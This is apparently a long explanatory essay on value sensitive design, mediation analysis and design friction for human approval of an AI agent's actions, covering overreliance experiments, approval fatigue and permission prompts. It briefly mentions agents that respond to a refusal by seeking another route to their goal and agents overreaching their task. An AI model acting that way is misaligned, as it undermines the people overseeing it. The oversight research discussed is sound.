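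A platform's owner can do far more than a developer who builds on it. When Apple gave users a new option to decide case by case whether an app could see their location, the change affected every app that used location data. Its later rule that apps must ask permission before tracking people had a similarly broad effect. An individual developer could have provided these protections only in their own app.

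Jacobs and colleagues conclude that a meaningful use of value sensitive design is "virtually non-viable" for developers at the periphery of such platforms. They limit this in a footnote to cases where the platform's decisions conflict with the value in question. A developer can still collect less data than the platform permits, or pursue a value that the platform's rules do not affect. The claim is convincing with that limit, though much narrower than it first appears.

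Their cases are phone apps and blockchains, but the same division probably applies to AI products. Suppose the office agent's vendor rents its language model from another company. The vendor can move the invoice onto the approval screen and choose which payments need a careful check. The other company decides how to train the model to summarise its work and how much of the model's activity the vendor can see. Any change that company makes to the model, including a mistake, would affect every agent built on it. The company will not necessarily use this control well, since Jacobs and colleagues note that platform owners also face conflicts between human values and cost or ease of use.

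A team at the periphery can look for a platform that suits its values better, but it may have little choice if it wants many users, because a few platforms dominate. It can also join other developers in pressuring the platform's owner, or take the problem to a regulator. Occasionally people with no formal influence redesign a product from outside. Pozzi and Tacq describe Turkopticon, a tool that adds workers' reviews to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The tool helps workers decide which tasks to accept, but it does not give them a minimum wage.

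### Signs of a failed exercise

The easiest failure to spot is a stakeholder list that contains only users and customers. Designers of computerised medical records often considered the interests of insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but paid too little attention to patients, who rarely used the systems but whose privacy was at stake. For the office agent, a warning sign would be a vendor that has interviewed nobody outside the firms that pay for the agent.

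Vague values are hard to notice because everyone can agree with them. To find them, a team can ask what result would show that the redesign had failed. If the stated aim is "meaningful human oversight" and no test result would show that the redesign had missed it, the team has not finished its conceptual work.

Jacobs and colleagues also cite a review which found that most practitioners do not repeat the three investigations throughout the design process, although the method's founders recommend it. In the cookie project, the researchers discovered the need for minimal distraction only after they had built something. If a team's definitions and requirements have not changed by the end, it probably learned little from the people it studied.

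The last sign is that nobody involved has the authority to change the product. Some researchers want design teams to include a values advocate, whose job is to identify values and deliberately build them in, but an advocate who can only give advice may be overruled whenever a deadline is at stake. Before the first interview, the team should find out who can change the default setting and who can delay a release. If either decision belongs to someone who has not agreed to take part, the team should get that person's agreement before it asks clerks and suppliers for their time. The team should also find out before the first interview which parts of the product belong to another company.

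## Predicting how the redesign will change its users: mediation analysis

A redesign can meet all of its team's requirements and still change its users in ways the team did not expect. Designers use mediation analysis to predict such changes before they finish the product. In *Materializing Morality*, the philosopher Verbeek (2006) derived the method from a theory of technological mediation.

### Perception and action

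Verbeek takes one half of the theory from Don Ihde, an American philosopher who held that instruments amplify some aspects of the world and reduce others. An infrared camera leaves out most of what the naked eye can see of a tree but shows whether the tree is healthy. Such changes can affect moral decisions. An ultrasound scan makes it easy to measure the thickness of a fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. Parents therefore come to see their unborn child partly in terms of health and disease, and may face a decision about the pregnancy that they would not have faced without the scan.

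The other half concerns action. Verbeek draws on Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour, who described products as having scripts, much as a play does. A speed bump invites drivers to slow down because it can damage their shock absorbers, and a plastic cup invites people to throw it away because it does not survive repeated washing. A product invites some actions and inhibits others, and the result can be something neither the user nor the designer intended. Someone who buys a microwave oven to prepare meals quickly may end up regularly eating ready meals alone.

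The concepts of invitation and inhibition largely overlap with affordances. Mediation analysis also covers perception, which matters for the invented office agent because its users approve payments at a glance. The agent's screen amplifies the payee and the amount and reduces everything else about the purchase. A clerk may therefore come to see payments as items in a queue, and that habit can persist after the vendor makes the invoice easier to open.

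Designers share control of these effects with users, who decide what a product is for. Inventors developed the telephone and the typewriter to help people who had difficulty hearing or seeing, and others turned them into general tools for communicating and writing. Ihde calls this openness to different uses multistability. A technology can also have unintended effects even when people use it as planned. Revolving doors keep out draughts, as their designers wanted, but they also keep out people in wheelchairs.

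Verbeek concludes that designers cannot simply build a morality into a product. The office agent's vendor, for instance, can make clerks open an invoice but not make them care whether it is right. The vendor can still make an informed guess about how clerks will respond, and change the design if the guess is worrying.

### Two ways to make the forecast

The simpler of Verbeek's two procedures relies on the designer's imagination. His example is Eternally Yours, a group of Dutch industrial designers who noticed that people throw most products away long before they wear out. The group looked for designs that would make owners more attached to their things. One was a couch with a pattern stitched into its velour that became visible only after long use. Another was an electric heater surrounded by ceramic shells, which its owners had to arrange to direct the warmth. The heater had to stand in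 the middle of the room, where people would gather round it like a campfire. Verbeek thinks owners were likely to become attached to these products, but he gives no figures on how long anyone kept them.

Imagining how a redesign will change its users takes little effort, and a team can do it on the first day. But designers tend to imagine users like themselves, and the people who design an office agent have probably never processed invoices for a living.

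The second procedure extends constructive technology assessment, a method that brings together users, pressure groups, companies and other affected parties while a product is still in development. They assess the design and try to agree on changes. Verbeek objects that participants focus on what they want and neglect what the product will do once people use it. He would also have them forecast how the product might change the way users perceive and act.

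At a meeting about the office agent, a clerk might predict that colleagues will learn to open an invoice without reading it. A supplier might predict that nobody will answer questions about payments the agent handled alone. Neither prediction requires technical knowledge, and a designer working alone could easily miss both. Verbeek concedes that even in a well-run meeting, participants will not foresee every effect. They may also fail to agree on whether to build the product. A manager who wants fewer clerks and a clerk who wants to keep the job can disagree about that even if they agree on what the product will do.

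### The checklist

Telling people to imagine the future gives them little to start from. *Technology design as experimental ethics* (Verbeek, 2013) therefore combines several researchers' work into a checklist that covers where an influence acts, what form it takes and what it affects.

An influence can be physical, cognitive or contextual. A turnstile acts physically on the body. An energy meter acts cognitively by giving people information that prompts them to switch off appliances. A reliable railway acts contextually by changing the surroundings in which people decide whether to drive to work.

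The form depends on how strong the influence is and whether people notice it, a classification that Verbeek takes from the design researcher Nynke Tromp:

| | People notice it | People tend not to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Coercive: a speed bump | Decisive: a building without a lift, where everybody has to use the stairs |
| **Weak** | Persuasive: a beep that reminds a driver to fasten the seat belt | Seductive: a coffee machine in a hallway, which leads colleagues to chat |

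An influence can affect an individual's experience or actions, or it can affect a group's practices or the shared ideas through which the group interprets the world. For example, a digital whiteboard changes what a teacher does with a pen and may also change the roles of teacher and pupils.

Three places, four forms and four kinds of effect give 48 combinations. The list is meant to prompt ideas, so a team does not need to find an example of each. It is most useful for finding social effects, which designers are likely to miss if they test a product on one person at a time.

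Suppose the office agent's vendor has redesigned its screen. Fixed rules now flag the 20 riskiest of each day's 200 payments, and clerks must open the invoice before they can approve a flagged payment. The other 180 appear further down in a compact list. A first analysis might look like this:

| Feature | Where it acts | Form | What it affects | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "approve" button stays inactive until the clerk opens the invoice | Physical | Coercive | Individual actions | Clerks open all 20 invoices, though they may not read them |
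| A notice explains the flag, such as a change of bank details | Cognitive | Persuasive | Individual experience | Clerks see the payment as a possible fraud |
| Flagged payments come first | Contextual | Seductive | Individual actions | Clerks check them while they are still fresh |
| The daily report to managers covers only flagged payments | Contextual | Decisive | Group practices | Managers allow no time for checking anything else |
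| The other payments carry no warning (unintended effect) | Cognitive | Seductive | Shared ideas | Staff come to believe that "not flagged" means "safe" |

The last row is the most worrying because it follows from the feature the vendor is proudest of. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30 payments a month are faulty and the rules flag 20 of them. Clerks who glance at everything catch one faulty payment in ten, so they find about two of the flagged ones and one of the others. After the redesign, they catch 18 of the flagged ones but stop looking at the rest. The total rises from three to 18, and the vendor can truthfully report a sixfold improvement. The people harmed by the ten unflagged errors, perhaps small suppliers whose invoices never trigger a rule, are slightly worse off.

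### From forecast to redesign

Once a team has listed the likely effects, it has to judge them. Verbeek adapted a four-step procedure for this from an earlier scheme for evaluating persuasive technology. First, the team considers the arguments for and against the effects it intends. Second, it does the same for effects it does not intend but can foresee. Third, it examines whether the form of each influence is acceptable. Verbeek expects many people to object less to road markings that slow drivers without their noticing than to smells that lead shoppers to buy more than they planned. Fourth, the team assesses the eventual outcomes, which may have little to do with its intentions. Speed bumps, for instance, can attract skateboarders, which may not make the road safer.

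Verbeek's worked example is a system for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a serious lung disease. Sensors record patients' activity and physical condition, and a website advises them how much to exercise. An ordinary ethical review would cover whether the system is safe, reliable and not too intrusive. A mediation analysis also predicts that patients may start to see their whole lives in medical terms, and that nurses may spend less time talking to patients and more time keeping the system running. In response, the designers could limit patients to two checks of their condition a day, and the rules for using the system could require regular visits to a nurse or doctor. Verbeek offers these as possible changes and does not report whether anyone tried them. The example shows how a prediction can lead to a specific design decision, but it is not evidence that the prediction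 was correct.

The office agent's vendor could respond to its own forecast by adding two randomly chosen payments to the daily list for careful checking. This would add about four minutes a day, and the whole review would still fit within an hour. Whenever a clerk found an error in one of these payments, everyone in the office would learn that the rules miss some errors. The vendor could also change the daily report to show managers how many payments nobody has read, which would make a hidden influence on staffing visible.

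### When the product changes the values themselves

Testing a product against a value is harder if the product changes what the value means to people. Ozkaramanli, Smits and colleagues call this problem techno-moral change, and Kudina (2024) studies its implications for the design, use and governance of technology in *Moral hermeneutics and technology*. The system for lung patients may be an example. It gives patients more autonomy by letting them manage more of their own treatment, but autonomy also comes to include taking the blame when the treatment goes wrong.

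*Values that Matter* (Smits, Ludden and colleagues, 2022) proposes a design method of the same name that deals with such changes. It combines mediation theory with technology assessment methods and an account of the different ways values change. Designers use it to evaluate a technology's moral effects while they are designing it, and then to design with those effects in mind. The paper illustrates the method with the redesign of a system that continuously monitors hospital patients' vital signs. In an early version, presented in a thesis by Smits, the designer identifies which values matter, examines how the technology affects them and then considers the relation between the user and those values.

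For the office agent, the team defined accountability as an employee's ability to explain why the firm made a payment. In the second step, the team would consider how the agent might change what counts as an explanation. If the agent gives a fluent reason with every payment, clerks may learn to repeat it, and managers may accept "the agent matched it to an order" as a sufficient answer. The firm would then keep passing its monthly test even as the test became a poorer measure of accountability. In the third step, the team would find out whether clerks still feel responsible for payments they can explain only in the agent's words.

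The team then has to decide whether to judge the product by the old meaning or the new one. The new one may be better, since people's idea of privacy or good care may improve once they have lived with a technology. But there is a good reason to keep the original definition on record for structural harms. If everyone gradually lowers their expectations, a survey of satisfied users will show no harm. Suppliers and former clerks, who have had less exposure to the agent, may notice a change that current users no longer see.

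Designers can also study such effects directly instead of only imagining them. Smits, van Goor and colleagues (2022) did this with patients in *Evaluating value mediation in patients with chronic low-back pain using virtual reality*, to clarify the role of empirical research in value sensitive design.

### Whether designers should steer people at all

Designers can use mediation analysis to avoid undesirable effects or, more controversially, to build in effects that they consider desirable. In the 1990s the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis argued that people should moralise their devices instead of one another. For example, a water-saving showerhead can limit water use, and a turnstile can make sure that passengers have tickets. He thought ordinary life would become impossible if everyone had to reflect on every lamp, shower and car journey. His proposal suits structural risk well because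 it does not depend on individual restraint.

Critics argued that it threatened both freedom and democracy. If technology deliberately steers people, they no longer decide for themselves, which the critics saw as a threat to human dignity. They added that the resulting behaviour is not moral, since someone who saves water because of a showerhead has not chosen to do so. They also argued that moral questions would pass from elected politicians to designers, leading to technocracy, or rule by experts.

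Verbeek has several replies to the objection about freedom. Laws also restrict what people may do, yet few people consider the ban on murder an insult to their dignity, so it is hard to see why a speed bump near playing children should be one. Technologies shape behaviour whether or not anyone intends it, so designers should take responsibility for the influence they already have. A product can also encourage people to act in a certain way without forcing them.

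The point about unavoidable influence persuasively rules out a neutral approval screen, but it does not show that every deliberate influence is acceptable, so a designer still has to justify each one. Inviting people also has a drawback, as Tromp's classification makes clear. A seductive design leaves people freer than a coercive one, but they are less likely to notice it and complain. A clerk will know that somebody has made a decision about their work if the "approve" button is inactive, but may not if their list arrives in a certain order.

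Verbeek concedes more on democracy. He accepts that devices, unlike laws, are not designed democratically. But he argues that ignoring the influence of devices would leave that influence entirely to designers, which is itself a form of technocracy. He therefore wants a democratic way of moralising technology, and this is the main reason he recommends constructive technology assessment. Whether that is enough depends on who runs the assessment and what happens afterwards. A vendor that chooses the participants and can ignore their conclusions has consulted people without giving them any power.

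Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein offer a well-known compromise. They recommend nudges, small changes that guide people but leave them free to do otherwise. For example, a canteen might put the salads within easy reach and still sell fried snacks. Verbeek doubts that this resolves the dispute, because it assumes people can escape influence whenever they choose. He would rather users learn to recognise how technologies affect them and work out how to live with that.

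The freedom to opt out raises a more practical difficulty when the harms are structural. Someone who ignores the salad mainly affects their own health, but a firm that switches off careful checks saves time and puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. The firm therefore cannot defend its choice by saying that it concerns nobody else.

### The selection environment

Mediation analysis already allows for the possibility that the market will reject a good design. Constructive technology assessment takes an evolutionary view of technology, in which designers produce variations and only some survive in the selection environment of buyers, users, rivals and rules. Verbeek points out that the comparison with biology is imperfect because design, unlike mutation, involves anticipating what will survive. Designers can find out early what consumers and regulators will accept, and avoid working for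 years on a product that will fail.

This foresight can work against a redesign. A vendor that expects customers to dislike the careful approval screen may drop it at the first meeting. Competition would then have eliminated the design before anyone could buy it, and a team that later looked for evidence of market pressure would find no lost sales.

Verbeek also admits that a desirable effect can make a product less useful or less attractive. Automatic speed control in cars would keep drivers within the speed limit, but some drivers value the feeling of freedom, and measures of this kind have met fierce resistance. He says that such trade-offs need a separate process of moral decision-making, which he does not describe. The heater from Eternally Yours has a similar problem, because its owner has to arrange the shells and sit nearby, while an ordinary radiator only has to be switched on. The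 designers hoped to engage people without demanding so much that nobody would use the product, and they could learn only from buyers whether they had succeeded.

The redesigned office agent takes a clerk about an hour a day, compared with 17 minutes for the original. A purchasing manager comparing the two will notice the difference immediately, but will probably not notice that suppliers now get better explanations. The team can at least make this conflict visible by inviting people who influence which design is chosen, such as purchasing managers, auditors, insurers and regulators, and asking each what would make the slower screen acceptable. If an auditor would accept it as evidence of proper controls, the vendor can use that as a selling point. If nobody present would pay for it or require it, the design probably needs support from outside the market.

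### The criticism from political economy

Several critics think that mediation theory pays too little attention to why companies make the products they do. Kaplan (2009), in *What things still don't do*, praised Verbeek's account of how technology shapes experience but said it neglected the conditions under which technology is produced and the social and political setting in which it is designed and used. In his 2009 review of *What things do*, Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who draws on Marx, called Verbeek's work a useful starting point rather than a destination.

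Feenberg makes the underlying argument in *Critical Constructivism*, though he doesn't mention Verbeek by name. Whatever their personal motives, managers under capitalism have to respond to the market and keep control of their workforce, or their firms will disappear. They also have "operational autonomy", Feenberg's term for the freedom to make technical decisions without consulting the people affected. Under these conditions, only a limited range of designs looks practical, and designs that would be better for workers or the public may never be seriously considered. Feenberg therefore holds that it is not enough to stress designers' ethical responsibilities. For example, a designer at the office agent's vendor could predict every effect correctly and still have to deliver the faster screen.

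Other Marxist critics go further, arguing that firms have little reason to let affected people share in design unless it is profitable or legally required, so constructive technology assessment will stay rare where it matters most. They also object that mediation theory treats capitalism as a background to which people must adapt, when it is a political arrangement that people could change. If a mediation analysis found that clerks would lose their understanding of payments, these critics would add that the clerks would also become cheaper and easier to replace, which would shift power to their employer.

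Verbeek (2013) replies in *Resistance is futile* that Feenberg relies too heavily on a contrast between oppression and liberation. Drawing on Michel Foucault's later work, he argues that power both acts on people from outside and helps make them who they are. This may be right, and Feenberg does not deny that technology shapes people. But it does little to help a clerk whose manager allows 20 minutes for 200 payments. The clerk needs to know who set that limit and what would persuade them to change it.

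Rosenberger (2024), in *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology*, has a better answer. Mediation theory belongs to postphenomenology, a school of philosophy that describes people's relations with technologies in detail. Rosenberger accepts that this school is not a political theory and has no account of capitalism, but notes that researchers can combine it with theories that have one. When one use of a product has become dominant, he suggests asking for whom and over whom it is dominant. Armrests on a public bench, for example, make little difference to most people who sit there but prevent homeless people from sleeping on it. Describing how the armrest affects the body is useful, as is explaining who wanted it and why.

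The two approaches may each be incomplete without the other. In *Democratic Potentialities and Toxic Actualities*, Gertz (2020) argues that Feenberg's theory can reveal the political potential of technologies but cannot explain their actual politics without postphenomenology. *Discovering subjectivity in the technosystem* (2020) combines insights from both. This reply is convincing, but it grants the critics' main point that mediation analysis, though it can forecast how a design will change its users, cannot explain on its own why firms prefer one design to another.

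A redesign team can partly make up for this by adding two columns to the checklist, one for who gains from each effect and one for who can reverse it. For example, managers gain from the belief that unflagged payments are safe because it saves them time, and the vendor gains because its product looks efficient. The vendor can change the list and managers can allow more time for it, but the small supplier harmed by the mistakes can do neither. When the people who gain from an effect also control the feature behind it, the team should expect them to leave the feature in place unless somebody gives them a reason to change it.

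## Adding friction: where, how much and for whom

The office agent's redesigned screen already adds some friction, because clerks have to open the invoice before they can approve a flagged payment. The vendor could also have slowed them down with a countdown or a question. The choice matters because clerks can use the added time to check the payment or just wait for a button to become active.

Designers usually add friction to AI products to reduce overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as relying on a system more than its abilities warrant, either by accepting a wrong output or by handing over a decision that a person should have kept. The paper treats overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, so a team can count it. A team also has to count the opposite failure, underreliance,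 in which people reject good advice. Clerks who refused every payment would never overrely on the agent, but the firm would stop paying its bills.

### Kinds of friction

Six kinds cover most of what a designer can do to an approval screen or a chatbot:

| Kind | What the user has to do | What it is for | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Wait before seeing or approving something | Gives people time to form an opinion | They do something else while they wait |
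| Confirmation | Take an extra step, such as typing the amount | Prevents slips | The step becomes automatic |
| Own view first | Record a judgment before seeing the AI's | Keeps the AI's answer from becoming the starting point | It can take as long as working unaided |
| Question | Say, for example, what the approval assumes | Draws attention to a weak point | People learn a stock answer |
| Batch review | Judge related actions together | Reduces interruptions and shows how actions fit together | One click can approve many errors |
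| Limit on volume | Work with fewer requests or shorter outputs | Keeps the material within what people can read | Important details drop out |

Most of these appear in Mitchell and colleagues' inventory for people who oversee AI agents, which lists four measures under "strategic friction." With pre-commitment, people write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, which also creates a record for later audits. Delay-and-choice lets people decide whether and when to see the AI's output, so a clerk can keep in practice by working without it. Reasoning probes are short questions at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind. Action gating requires explicit verification before the agent takes a consequential step, and may offer several options instead of one to accept or reject.

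Mitchell and colleagues put batch review under a separate heading, decision design, because its purpose is to save attention for the decisions that need it. In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. Software can first check anything that needs no judgment, such as whether the sums on an invoice add up. They recommend combining several measures, including some outside the software. Breaks and job rotation help even when a reviewer is too tired to notice the fatigue. Employers can also drop targets that reward volume and make sure that the person who approves an action does not benefit from approving it. These measures are proposals drawn from research on automation and human-computer interaction, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on agents.

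*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* reports a small experiment in which 24 people did short writing tasks with six versions of a chatbot, each made harder to use in a different way. One version limited every reply to a single sentence. Another required a prompt of at least 20 words and kept the reply to about half the prompt's length. A third blurred the reply unless the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together. Compared with an ordinary chatbot, all six took longer, felt like more work and gave people a stronger sense that the text was their own, but their effects on memory varied. Friction helped when the effort went into formulating, interpreting or assembling the answer, and got in the way when it went into satisfying the constraint. Similarly, making a clerk copy the bank details from an invoice ensures that they at least look at them,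 which making them hold down four keys would not.

### What the experiments found

A cognitive forcing function is friction that makes people think for themselves before accepting a machine's advice. The idea comes partly from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in an often-cited experiment.

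Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each one, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two conventional designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also warned them when the AI was unsure. Three other designs used forcing functions, which made people click to see the suggestion, decide for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. A sixth design had no AI. Each participant used two designs, chosen at random.

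| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions clearly reduced overreliance but did not improve overall results, and people who used them still did much worse than people with no AI on the cases the AI got wrong. A rough calculation from the averages suggests a reason. When the AI was right, people in the forcing designs seem to have chosen correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 72% in the conventional designs, so they may have rejected some good advice along with the bad. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether making people wait is better or worse than making them decide first.

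Buçinca and colleagues also reported that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this is limited. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system frequently were too small to rule out chance. A correlation across participants is better evidence, as those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A vendor that chose its approval screen by customer satisfaction could therefore easily choose a less safe one.

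The 2021 experiment used short tasks with one correct answer, while people now use AI to write long texts and plan work. It also left open whether a delay helps by itself or only because some people use it to think. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations. In the study, 398 participants in four groups wrote an essay on the four-day working week. One group had no AI and another had an ordinary chatbot. A third group began with an assistant that coached them but did not write for them. Once their essay contained a position and a supporting claim, they could switch to an assistant that wrote text. The fourth group had the same two assistants, but could switch after the time it had taken someone in the third group to unlock the second one, regardless of what they had written. Afterwards, everyone judged eight AI-written passages, four of which contained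 errors, without AI help.

People who had to earn access spent longer on the essay than those with an ordinary chatbot but less time on the passages, and their total time was not reliably different. Compared with the timed-access group, they asked the assistant for more help, judged the passages faster, and were about as good at finding errors and better at identifying their type. The researchers recruited the timed-access group later rather than assigning people to it at random, so other differences between the groups may have affected the results. Even so, the result favours friction that ends when people have done some relevant work. For the office agent, the "approve" button could become active once the clerk has entered the invoice total, instead of after 60 seconds.

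The evidence for asking people questions about an AI's plan is less convincing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second answered what-if questions about changing a key step, a third answered both sets and a fourth answered neither. The questions about assumptions led to less overreliance than the what-if questions, and the paper recommends them. But they did not reliably work better than no questions. In a model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who answered them had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with people who answered no questions. Until someone explains this conflict, designers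 have little reason to expect either set of questions to help. Participants rated the two sets together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not make them reliably more accurate.

Forcing functions can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three of them did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric violence risk. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem without it.

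This second finding suggests that a designer should make checking easier before making approval harder. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) use "epistemic access" to mean a user's practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output. They argue that relying on an output is not justified without it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes an approval prompt that does not give the user this access. It asks permission to run a short, routine-looking command, which starts a script whose contents the user cannot see. Adding a 30-second wait would not help the user check the script, because its contents would still be hidden.

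### Where to spend a reviewer's time

People can check only so much in a day, so a team has to decide which requests deserve attention. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, five of them harmful. All the figures in this example are invented. A firm could ask an employee to approve every request in 10 seconds, or to examine only the 15 riskiest for a minute each:

| | Approve all 100 | Review the 15 riskiest |
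|---|---|---|
| Time | 100 × 10 seconds, about 17 minutes | 15 × 60 seconds, 15 minutes |
| Harmful requests the employee sees | 5 | 4 |
| Share of those the employee catches | 30% | 80% |
| Harmful requests stopped | 1.5 | 3.2 |

Selective review stops more than twice as many harmful requests in slightly less time. Glancing at the other 85 requests as well would add about 14 minutes and, at a 30% catch rate, stop another 0.3 harmful requests on average.

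The result depends first on how well the firm ranks the requests. If it picked 15 at random, they would include 0.75 harmful ones on average, and the employee would stop only 0.6. To match approving everything, the 15 must include about 1.9 harmful requests on average, two and a half times the random average. An attacker who knows the ranking rule can also undermine it, for instance by keeping a false invoice just below the amount that triggers a review.

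It also depends on how much better people get at catching harmful requests when they have more time. If four harmful requests are among the 15, selective review stops more of them than reviewing everything does, as long as the employee catches more than 37.5% of the four. But it is uncertain how much more time helps. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group of participants had to review all 18 of an agent's actions. For another group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and sent participants the other ten, which included all seven that went beyond the agent's task. The second group spent about 12 seconds on each request instead of eight, but still blocked only 54% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the first group. At those catch rates, reviewing all 100 requests in the invented example would stop 3.0 harmful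 ones, and selective review would stop 2.2.

That experiment took about 11 minutes, so people who had to approve every action had little time to tire. Some of the overreach also looked helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which more than 80% of both groups allowed. Requiring approval for every action may work much less well over a full day. In the test of Claude Code by Anthropic, people refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. A firm choosing between the two arrangements should measure both catch rates with its own staff, both early and late in the day.

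Finally, the calculation treats all harmful requests as equally bad. Suppose the four that the ranking finds would cost $1,000 each, and the one it misses would cost $20,000. Requiring approval for every request would then prevent an expected loss of $7,200, and selective review only $3,200. The ranking should therefore reflect the size of the possible loss as well as its likelihood.

This reasoning underlies proposals to add more friction when relying on an output is riskier. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes such "risk-adaptive screening" as the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security. It compares this with two easier ways to reduce interruptions. One is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage it can do. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission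 prompts by 84%, but it works only if someone has set the sandbox's limits correctly. The other is to ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step.

The same paper, from May 2026, said that no product yet used risk-adaptive screening. Anthropic's auto mode now comes close, since it blocks actions that look dangerous and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Unlike the invented example, it usually leaves the decision to software instead of sending the riskiest requests to a person.

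For the office agent, a regular payment to a known supplier might need only an occasional random check. If a supplier's bank details have changed, the clerk might have to copy the new details from the invoice and confirm them by phone. For a large transfer that the bank cannot reverse, a second employee might have to record a decision before seeing the first employee's. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone, which would help people see why some requests take longer.

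### How friction fails

Friction can fail through approval fatigue, as reviewers tire of repeated requests. Habit has much the same effect. If the last 300 payments were fine, a reviewer starts to click "approve" automatically. Agents commonly respond to a refusal by looking for another way to reach their goal, which can make matters worse. A clerk who turns down one request and then receives a slightly different one may conclude that refusing achieves nothing.

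Mitchell and colleagues list several signs of declining attention. Reviewers may spend less time on each review while approving at the same rate, or spend no extra time when the agent's work becomes more complex. They may disagree with the agent less often as the day goes on, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

None of these signs is conclusive. Suppose the office agent's clerks spend 60 seconds on each flagged payment in January and 15 in June, and approve 95% in both months. They may have stopped reading, or they may have learned where errors usually appear. The firm can find out by planting false invoices, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, and preventing the software from paying them. If the clerks catch 16 of 20 in January and 17 in June, they have become more efficient. If they catch only 6 in June, the friction has stopped working and the firm should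 change it or give the clerks more rest.

This kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. They add that a measure can stop being informative once it becomes a target. If clerks learn that a review under 30 seconds counts against them, they can leave the invoice open while they answer email. A firm could reduce both problems by reporting results only for the whole team and using them only to change the design or the workload.

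Workarounds are easier to detect because they often show up in the settings. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either switched off its permission prompts or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. About half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules are broad enough to permit nearly any command. Because many users may no longer see the prompts a product still includes, a team should count how many people see each prompt before deciding whether it works.

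The designers of the experimental chatbots expected workarounds too. They stopped people from padding a prompt with repeated sentences, and in one version they disabled copying so that nobody could paste a reply elsewhere and read it without the time limit. Each fix also restricts people with a good reason to do what it prevents, such as someone who copies text to read it in a larger font.

Friction can also burden people who never needed it. If one clerk in ten approves carelessly and every clerk has to wait, careful clerks do nine tenths of the waiting. Even a small obstacle can shut some users out completely. A person with the use of only one hand, for example, may be unable to hold down four keys in different corners of the keyboard. The condition used by Su and colleagues is fairer to people who don't need friction, because someone who quickly forms an argument gets the full assistant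 quickly. But their method relies on software that recognises positions and claims in an essay, and it would be harder to recognise that somebody has understood an invoice.

The people who most need friction may benefit from it least. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed demanding mental work, a trait known as need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. On the simpler task of choosing which ingredient to replace, both groups improved by a similar amount, roughly 20 percentage points. These results are a reason to look for unequal benefits, but they do not show that such benefits always occur.

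People's attitudes to friction also differ. *Drag or Traction* (2026) studied friction in AI tools for generating design ideas. One participant called the friction "liberating" and another compared it to a game. A third, who had copied the AI's output word for word when there was no friction, rejected the friction designed to prevent this. If a firm makes friction optional, the people who rely on the AI most may be the first to opt out.

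Occupation may matter too. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher, Riva, who thinks professionals in medicine or law may be more willing to accept friction, while consumers usually abandon systems that demand effort. This is an expert's opinion, but it seems plausible. A doctor is answerable for a wrong diagnosis and often cannot choose the hospital's software, while a consumer who finds a chatbot tiresome can quickly switch to another.

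### Whether the law should require friction

If customers abandon demanding products, a company may achieve little by adding friction on its own, which is one argument for requiring every company to add it. In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023), Brett Frischmann and Susan Benesch argue that digital products routinely remove friction, that some friction serves the public, and that governments can sometimes require it without violating freedom of speech.

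Their title refers to a doctrine in American constitutional law. A government may regulate when, where and how people speak if the rule does not depend on what they say, serves a significant public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, and leaves them other ways to communicate. In 1989, for example, the Supreme Court upheld New York City's control of the volume at concerts in Central Park. By analogy, a rule that made everyone wait briefly before forwarding a message to thousands of people would regulate how people speak without restricting what they say.

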